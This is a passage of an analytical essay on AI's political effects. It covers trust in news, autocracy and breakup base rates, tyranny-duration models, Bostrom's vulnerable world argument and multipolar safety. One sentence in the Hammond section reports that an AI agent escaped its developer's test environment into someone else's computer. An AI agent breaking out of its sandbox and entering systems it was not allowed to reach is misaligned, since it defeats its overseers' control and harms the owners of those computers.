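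Surveys on whether voters can agree about facts show just as little change. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (2025), eight in ten adults said that voters of the two parties can't agree on basic facts. Nearly as many said so in 2018, according to Pew's *Republicans and Democrats agree*. Most Americans already held this view before generative AI was widely used, so generative AI did not convince them of it.

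Other polls are gloomier. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) reports that only a third of Americans trust the media, slightly more than the record low of 2025. That poll, by Gallup, sets a higher bar by asking whether the media report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". In a survey described in Mediaite's *New CNN Poll* (2026), 55 percent of Americans said they trusted nobody to tell them about politics, and no more than 5 percent chose any single outlet. A University of Oxford survey of 48 countries found that trust in news has fallen to 37 percent, the lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015. AI may have contributed to that decline, but a survey of trust can't separate its effect from that of politics. In the United States, trust was low before ChatGPT and has not collapsed since, so the prediction of a collapse looks wrong there.

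Hammond also expected several AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers, in a way that would remind experts of the Morris worm, which infected roughly a tenth of all computers online in 1988. The prediction has come true in the loose sense that at least one agent has got out of its developer's test environment and into someone else's computer. It is wrong so far if it means infection on the scale of the Morris worm, because a self-spreading program that infected even 1 percent of today's computers would be hard to miss.

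He predicted that cyberattacks and the value of AI would set off a global rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications. So far he has been wrong about computing, since private companies still own most of the largest data centers.

Hammond's predictions about telecommunications were more accurate. The internet is splitting up, as Hammond expected, but mainly because rulers want to censor it. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, describes how Kyrgyzstan nationalized a telecom company in July 2025, then made every provider send its international traffic through it. Russia keeps a list of approved services that are supposed to stay available during shutdowns. Iran cut most of its people off from the internet for about 88 days starting in February 2026. By May, Iranian telecom companies were selling access to the global internet at five times the usual price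 to customers who consented to surveillance.

Hammond's last prediction was that platforms would restrict access to keep out bots, and that discussion would move to secure apps such as Signal. Restrictions have arrived, but their purpose is to protect children. By June 2026, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries that Vesteinsson covers had proposed, passed or introduced age checks for social media or other non-pornographic sites. Australia's ban on under-16s had led platforms to delete around 5 million accounts by March. The checks often involve face scans or identity documents, whereas Hammond imagined cryptography that proves someone is human without revealing who they are. Young Australians also find the checks easy to evade. In one early survey, 85 percent of children under 16 were still using social media.

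The move of political conversation to secure apps is nearly impossible to test from outside, because outsiders can't read the messages. Researchers could ask people where they discuss politics, but they could only see a change if they had asked the same question in 2023.

Hammond therefore predicted events better than he explained them, which weakens the rest of his forecast. He expected platforms and governments to put up barriers because AI was getting out of hand, which would have been an early sign of states losing control. Instead, governments ordered many of the barriers. A government that can make platforms delete millions of accounts, or send a whole country's traffic through one company, doesn't look close to giving way to private cities.

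### Base rates for autocracy and breakup

Past trends are another way to estimate what will happen. By V-Dem's count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The difference is within the margin of error, since 21 countries are close enough to the dividing line that they could belong on either side. The direction is clearer, with 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 becoming more democratic. The number of closed autocracies, the most repressive type, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35.

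The size of the decline in democracy depends on whether one counts countries or people. The average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995, but the average person lives under a government about as democratic as in 1978. The dates differ because large countries have done worse than small ones. India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan are autocracies by V-Dem's measure, and 74 percent of the world's people now live in autocracies.

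AI can't have started the decline of democracy, because the level of democracy experienced by the average person peaked in 2003 and the number of liberal democracies peaked in 2009, before police widely used facial recognition. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) attributes the largest declines of the past 20 years to wars, coups, elected leaders who eroded democratic institutions, and crackdowns by authoritarian rulers.

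Freedom House's ratings of every country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free give an estimate of how often countries change status. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free. The other 11 lost that status at some point, a rate of about 0.7 percent a year. Of the countries that were Not Free in 2005, 71 percent have remained so, so about 1.7 percent left the category each year. If that rate continued for a century, about 18 percent of today's Not Free countries would stay Not Free throughout.

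A country can stay Not Free for longer than a single regime lasts, because one dictatorship can replace another. Syria was still rated Not Free in 2025 after its old rulers had fallen, although its score rose by five points. Few autocracies begin to democratize, but about 70 percent of those that do succeed, according to Nord and colleagues.

Internet freedom has also declined, for the sixteenth consecutive year, with Vesteinsson reporting that conditions worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8. Those numbers can't be compared directly with earlier years because the survey dropped 34 countries for this edition. Bangladesh, which began reforms after protesters drove out its longtime leader, improved the most, and the Gambia has kept improving since its own ruler fell almost a decade ago. Digital repression has so far been reversible once the ruler is gone. But V-Dem downgraded Bangladesh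 to a closed autocracy in 2025, when an unelected interim government was in charge, so a country can become freer online without elected leaders.

States break up far less often than they become autocratic. By a rough count, about ten countries have lost territory to a new, widely recognized state since 1945, not counting colonies that gained independence. They include Pakistan in 1971, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Sudan in 2011. With around 150 countries in a typical year, each country's chance of breaking up is less than 0.1 percent a year. For a country to have a 20 percent chance of breaking up within 20 years, that rate would have to rise more than tenfold, to about 1.1 percent a year.

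Singapore, which separated from Malaysia in 1965, is the only city-state those breakups produced. Its government is an ordinary one, although Hammond expects cities to copy a corporate model from it. Armed groups much more often seize territory without founding a recognized country. In 2025, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher, and resistance forces and ethnic militias were fighting the army in Myanmar. This kind of fragmentation is already common in weak states and doesn't require AI.

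All these rates come from a world in which rulers needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. If AI removes that need, the old rates will no longer apply, and the data can't show how much they will change. Also, if more countries become closed autocracies after buying AI surveillance, the trend alone won't show whether the technology helped cause the change or whether rulers who were already tightening control bought it. The rates are still useful as a baseline, because anyone who predicts a dramatic change then has to say how large it must be.

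### Published probabilities

An 80,000 Hours guide from about 2024 is one of the few sources to show how it reached its estimate. It gives a 25 percent chance that, in roughly the next century, technology makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself permanently, a 25 percent chance that someone tries if it is possible, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives about a 0.3 percent chance of permanent entrenchment.

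Doubling all three of these guesses raises the result eightfold, to 2.5 percent. The 25 percent chance that someone tries looks particularly low, since a century would give dozens of dictators the opportunity, and several past rulers spent public money on trying to live longer. If an attempt were certain, the total would be about 1.3 percent, though many attempts would be weak.

The calculation also assumes that the regime must gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. But the guide also describes how a government could entrench itself in a single large country with technology it copied or bought, which doesn't require such an advantage. That route should have its own estimate, which would probably be higher.

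In 2008, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government within a thousand years. His estimate depends heavily on how many countries there are. It drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 percent if only one country is left. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5 percent figure would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. Most of the risk in Caplan's estimate therefore comes from political unification, and less from what technology can do for a dictator, so some fragmentation would make his worst case less likely.

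Hammond gives no probability for fragmentation, and Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for the size of their consequences. Anyone giving useful odds would first have to define the outcome precisely, as the Centre for Future Generations does. For example, it counts an international AI safety agreement only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding restrictions on AI development.

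For fragmentation, forecasters could similarly estimate the chance that, by 2045, any city of more than a million people in a rich country will run its own border checks against the national government's wishes. For public information, they could estimate the chance that fewer than 30 percent of Americans will have at least some trust in national news. People with opposing theories could answer both questions and later check who was right.

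### Why countries may end up differently

A worldwide scenario has to come true in many countries at once. Suppose ten countries each have an 80 percent chance of becoming surveillance states, independently of one another. The chance that all ten do is only about 11 percent. But countries influence each other by buying the same software and copying each other's laws, so a uniform outcome is more likely than this calculation implies. It is still less likely than people would expect from a single country's odds.

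Recent history also suggests that outcomes will differ between countries. Most Free and Not Free countries have kept their status. Of the countries that were Partly Free in 2005, fewer than half still are, while nineteen became Not Free and nine became Free. Access to technology doesn't explain the split very well. In 2026, Estonia had the freest internet in Vesteinsson's survey and Iran had one of the three least free, although both had spent years building digital government.

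If this pattern continues, most existing autocracies will use AI to tighten control, and most countries with strong courts and honest elections will adapt, some of them badly. More of the countries in between will lose freedom than gain it. Fragmentation will mostly affect states that already struggle to control their territory. Hammond also forecasts a mix of police states, failed states and open societies in the 2040s. His least convincing prediction is that most of the United States will be among the failed states. Freedom House has lowered the country's score by 12 points since 2005, but it is still 81 out of 100. The recent losses come largely from a president gaining power, which is the opposite of state failure.

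Outcomes can differ within a country too. Iranians who can afford the expensive internet packages have different access to information than their neighbors do. And even if many countries were free, most people might still not be, since the largest populations already live under autocracy.

A single outcome would become much more likely if one state got so far ahead in AI that it could dictate to the rest, or if several governments merged into one. Neither has happened, and the leading AI companies and countries are still only slightly ahead of their rivals. The prediction of mixed outcomes also has a weakness, because almost any future would fit it. A stricter version would be that the old rates will roughly hold, with about one Free country losing that status every two years. If three or four a year began losing it soon after their governments adopted AI surveillance, a worldwide shift toward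 surveillance states would look much more likely.

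## How dangerous each scenario is, and whether it can be reversed

An unlikely scenario can still deserve a lot of attention if it would do enough harm. Four useful measures for comparing the scenarios are how many people each would harm, how badly, for how long, and how much it would raise the chance of an even worse catastrophe.

### Four measures of danger

Autocracy already affects the most people. About 6 billion live under it, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, and the analysis site Re: Russia puts 2.3 billion of them in closed autocracies. Nord and colleagues report that 41 percent of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2005. Few of them live in a fully developed surveillance state, but their governments could buy or copy the technology.

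Some autocracies cause far more suffering than others. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and totalitarian regimes together killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to 80,000 Hours. Cambodia's rulers had almost no technology, so a regime can commit mass murder without good surveillance. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg, cited by Re: Russia, finds that today's turn toward autocracy is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

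Fragmentation harms fewer people at once, but it can be just as deadly for those it harms. The Holy Roman Empire consisted of hundreds of small territories when the Thirty Years' War broke out in 1618. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says the war killed nearly half of the empire's people. Many historians give lower figures, but even a fifth would be a far greater share than most modern wars have killed.

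A degraded information environment affects almost everyone, but most of the harm is indirect. People can die when courts or crowds act on false beliefs, as when early modern Europeans executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. MacAskill and Moorhouse use that example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall, but they worry that poor reasoning will also lead to bad decisions about other dangers. For example, a public that no longer believes warnings might ignore a real one about a new weapon.

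| Scenario | Who is harmed | How badly | For how long | Effect on worse catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance state | Possibly billions | From lost freedom to mass murder | Decades so far, perhaps far longer with AI | Could stop small groups, but could take reckless risks itself |
| Fragmentation | Mostly people in weak states | War, hunger and extortion | Years to generations | Makes dangerous projects harder to stop |
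| Degraded information environment | Almost everyone | Usually mildly, sometimes fatally | Unknown | Makes other mistakes more likely |
| Free societies adapt | Fewer people | Mostly limited abuses and attacks | As long as the limits hold | Leaves some risk of a mass-casualty attack |

### Why duration can matter most

A simple model shows how much depends on whether people can escape a tyranny. Suppose every country is either free or a tyranny. Each decade, a free country has a 2 percent chance of becoming a tyranny (the entry rate), and a tyranny has a 20 percent chance of becoming free (the exit rate). These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

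The share of countries under tyranny stops changing when as many enter as leave. With 1,000 countries, that happens at about 91 tyrannies, since 2 percent of the 909 free countries is about 18 and 20 percent of the 91 tyrannies is also about 18. In general:

long-run share under tyranny = entry rate / (entry rate + exit rate)

Here the share is 2/(2 + 20), or 9 percent, which is also the share of time that any one country spends under tyranny in the long run. If the exit rate falls to 1 percent, the share rises to 2/(2 + 1), or 67 percent, even though the entry rate is unchanged, because the average tyranny lasts 1,000 years instead of 50. With no exit, the share tends to 100 percent for any entry rate above zero.

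The long run can take a very long time to arrive, though. The table starts with every country free.

| Exit rate per decade | Under tyranny after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 8 percent | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 63 percent | 67 percent |
| None | 18 percent | 87 percent | 100 percent |

After a century, permanent tyranny looks no worse than tyranny that lasts 1,000 years on average. The difference matters mainly to people who care about distant generations. Someone who thinks only about the next few decades should worry more about how countries become tyrannies than about whether tyranny is permanent. But prevention alone can't solve the long-run problem. If countries leave tyranny at a rate of 20 percent, halving the rate at which they enter it cuts the long-run share of tyrannies from 9 percent to 5 percent.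 If they never leave, halving the entry rate only delays the outcome.

The model leaves out foreign rivals, which have ended several of the worst regimes. Bryan Caplan argued in a post for Econlib (2005) that rivals also create a dilemma for the regimes that survive. A totalitarian regime needs loyal successors to last, so it has to shield them from foreign ideas, but a regime that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because it could isolate everyone. AI that replaces soldiers and officials could lower the exit rate even without a world government.

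An evolutionary psychologist objects in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* that no social condition could be permanent for a species that keeps evolving. This is probably right, but evolution might take tens of thousands of years to make people harder to oppress, and a tyranny that lasted a tenth as long would still be the worst in history.

### How often lost democracies recover

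The model also assumes that old and new tyrannies are equally likely to end. V-Dem studied 99 periods between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became significantly less democratic. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them. But in 46 percent of the 99 periods, the country became a democracy again, on average within about five years of the decline's start. Almost no country whose decline lasted more than a decade got back to its earlier level of democracy.

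The exit rate therefore seems to start high and then drop sharply. A regime's age may not be the only reason. Countries with strong courts and well-organized oppositions probably recover first, so those still under autocracy after ten years may have been harder cases from the start. Either way, a new autocrat who survives the first decade has a good chance of staying, so AI could do lasting damage just by helping the ruler through those years, even if it doesn't make the regime permanent.

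V-Dem found that recoveries usually involved some combination of independent courts, fair elections, a united opposition and mass protest. Protest is more dangerous when police can identify protesters afterward, but that ability doesn't stop a judge from ruling against the government. Courts and election offices are therefore especially worth protecting in the early years.

Fragmentation can be just as hard to reverse. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and its successors have never regained control of the whole country. Some parts of public information may recover faster than others. Trust in news can rise within a year, as it did in the United States in 2026, but a town that loses its only newspaper may never get another.

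### How one scenario leads to another

People who fear violence or chaos may accept a strong ruler who promises to end it. Royal control of the English press collapsed in 1641, and civil war broke out the following year. The fighting left the army in charge, and its commander, Oliver Cromwell, dismissed Parliament by force in 1653 and became Lord Protector. Two years later his government shut down all but the official newsbooks, the newspapers of the time. In his series for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond sees the same pattern over a longer period, with printing first helping to cause civil wars across Europe and eventually leading to stronger nation-states.

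Cromwell's military rule, which disorder had helped to produce, ended over the usual problem of succession. He died in 1658, his son couldn't control the army, and the monarchy returned in 1660. AI could make such an ending less likely if it gave a ruler's successor an army that obeyed automatically.

Weak states also tempt their neighbors. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single member of parliament could block any law, which left the government unable to pay for a large army. Russia, Prussia and Austria took its territory in three stages between 1772 and 1795. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia invaded the following year, and Poland did not regain independence until 1918. A failing state may run out of time to adapt because its neighbors benefit from its weakness.

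Conquest can also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Russia grew from a regional power in the mid-1500s into an empire by 1900, partly because of better military technology. It still benefits from that territory, long after its rivals caught up. A country that led in AI for only a few years could seize land in that time and hold it for centuries.

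Repression can provoke a revolt that brings down the ruler, and the danger is greatest for a ruler who still depends on people willing to disobey. In the summer of 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a quota system for government jobs. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The killings turned a dispute about jobs into a campaign to remove her. On August 5 she fled to India, after the army had refused to fire on the crowds. Iran's government killed far more people in January 2026 but survived because its forces kept shooting.

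A successful revolt doesn't always bring freedom. Libyan rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 with NATO's help, and rival governments and militias have divided the country for most of the period since. Some Libyans then supported another military strongman, Khalifa Haftar, because he promised order.

### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few governments can produce. Even if nearly everyone had refused to use the simpler bomb, a few people would have destroyed cities, and no government could have banned all glass and metal.

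Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines this devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

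Three features of today's world create the danger. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The police would have to stop them before they act.

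His most extreme solution is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones continuously send recordings to AI systems. If the AI detects something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can speak to the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

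False positives would be a serious problem. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But if one person in a million is a plotter, a test that is 99 percent accurate would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every real one. The panopticon would have an advantage over software that predicts who is dangerous, because it could wait until someone started building a weapon. Officers could also question people before arresting them, so many false alarms would not lead to an arrest.

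Bostrom says his argument is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether governments should build this system, because both could help despots. He considers building the system in advance but not using it fully until a threat appears, since governments might have only days to react. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could easily put the system into full use. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent groups before anyone could use it, though he is unsure how well that would work.

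Huemer (2020), a libertarian philosopher, reaches a similar worry from the opposite political direction in *The Case for Tyranny*. He calls the argument one of the few against liberty that he finds hard to answer. As technology improves, people can do more with less money and skill, and almost any powerful tool can also cause harm. Huemer doubts that targeted bans would be enough, because nobody can foresee every dangerous invention. He also thinks defense usually costs more than attack. For example, when the Soviet Union considered building missile defenses, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara warned that the United States would respond by building more missiles. If constant monitoring is the only answer, Huemer wants government officials to be monitored too.

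### Whether permanent tyranny is the worse danger

Caplan thinks tyranny is the worse danger. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he warned people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". His ranking depends partly on his view that the other dangers were small. He had written a chapter on totalitarianism for a book about catastrophes, and of all the catastrophes it covered, only nuclear war made him hesitate. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is likely could accept everything he says about tyranny and still choose more surveillance.

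As a made-up example, suppose that over a century, total surveillance would cut the chance of an attack that kills 15 percent of humanity from 10 percent to 1 percent, but raise the chance of permanent world tyranny from 1 percent to 5 percent. It would remove nine percentage points of one risk and add four of the other, so it would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than 2.25 times as bad as the attack.

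Many people would say that permanent tyranny is much more than twice as bad as an attack that leaves survivors, because the survivors could rebuild, while every later generation would live under the tyranny. But if the attack would kill everyone, the harm would be permanent too. Surveillance would then look better unless tyranny was more than twice as bad as extinction. 80,000 Hours suggests that permanent tyranny could be as bad as extinction or even worse, but this doesn't settle whether it is more than twice as bad. The case for extreme surveillance is therefore much stronger against threats that could end humanity than against those that meet only Bostrom's 15 percent threshold.

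The numbers also depend on surveillance working and on its operators using it for the intended purpose. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* doubts both. It argues that a global surveillance state would have to hold on to power, so it would crush dissent and look for scapegoats. If 15 percent of the population strongly resisted, killing them would reach Bostrom's threshold. Such a state would also want the most dangerous weapons, and might suppress research that could have protected people from them.

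The essay proposes speeding up research instead, in the hope that every dangerous technology has an antidote. A vaccine or better protective equipment can stop an engineered virus without anyone watching the person who made it. If many people work on many problems at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or at the same time. The weak point is the delay between inventing an antidote and delivering it. A virus can spread around the world in weeks, while factories need months to make billions of doses of vaccine.

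The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the threat is growing. In his reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says nobody had shown him data that small groups are becoming steadily more destructive. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that a nuclear weapon is roughly as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle and that heavier weapons need large support teams. This is good evidence about the past, but AI could do much of a support team's work. Bostrom's argument also requires only one terrible discovery, which might come without any earlier trend.

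Narrower measures are a better place to start than a panopticon, and Bostrom himself suggests several. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, or have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These measures wouldn't protect against an unexpected threat, but they would affect a few thousand specialists instead of everyone. A later government could also repeal them much more easily than it could dismantle a surveillance system it relied on to stay in power.

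### Whether many centers of power make the world safer

In Hammond's scenario, no government is left to stop the superintelligence project in a private city. He concludes that the order in which AI risks arrive matters. A society might survive fragmentation but lose the institutions it needs for a more dangerous stage. If he is right, fragmentation is much more dangerous than we would judge from the number of people it kills directly.

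Hammond assumes that a strong government would stop a reckless project, but the government might be running the project itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries willing to cut corners on safety could get ahead of more careful ones, which would then feel pressure to do the same. A government in such a race has a reason to protect its most dangerous laboratory. Hammond's argument is strongest when a government has the power to stop a project and feels secure enough not to want it.

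*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at one in four if the leading AI project tries to make one nation dominant, and at three in four if it seeks an outcome in which no nation dominates. These numbers are one author's guesses, and most of the essay's examples of outcomes without a dominant nation rely on inspections or treaties. The guesses therefore support a world of several capable states, which is very different from Hammond's weak government surrounded by private cities.

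Having many centers of power limits the damage from any one mistake. If one country adopts a harsh censorship law, people elsewhere can criticize it, take in refugees and avoid copying it. Bostrom accepts that a captured world government could end political progress because nobody would be left to try an alternative. But he also notes that a reckless step becomes more likely as more people are able to take it. If 20 independent laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of releasing something catastrophic, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent.

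Which effect matters more depends on whether a mistake stays local. The harm from bad laws and failed economic policies mostly does, so it is safer to leave those decisions to many governments. An engineered virus or an uncontrolled superintelligence would spread across borders, so every country has an interest in how the others handle them. This is a reason for strict common rules on a few technologies, which don't require a common government for everything else.

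Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for such rules. During the Cold War, decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers knew they could be destroyed. Yet only nine states have these weapons, partly because of treaties, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Governments achieved this without watching everyone on Earth, but it helped that bomb material is very hard to make. The same approach could work for advanced AI chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but it would be much harder to apply to a virus that someone could make with ordinary laboratory equipment.
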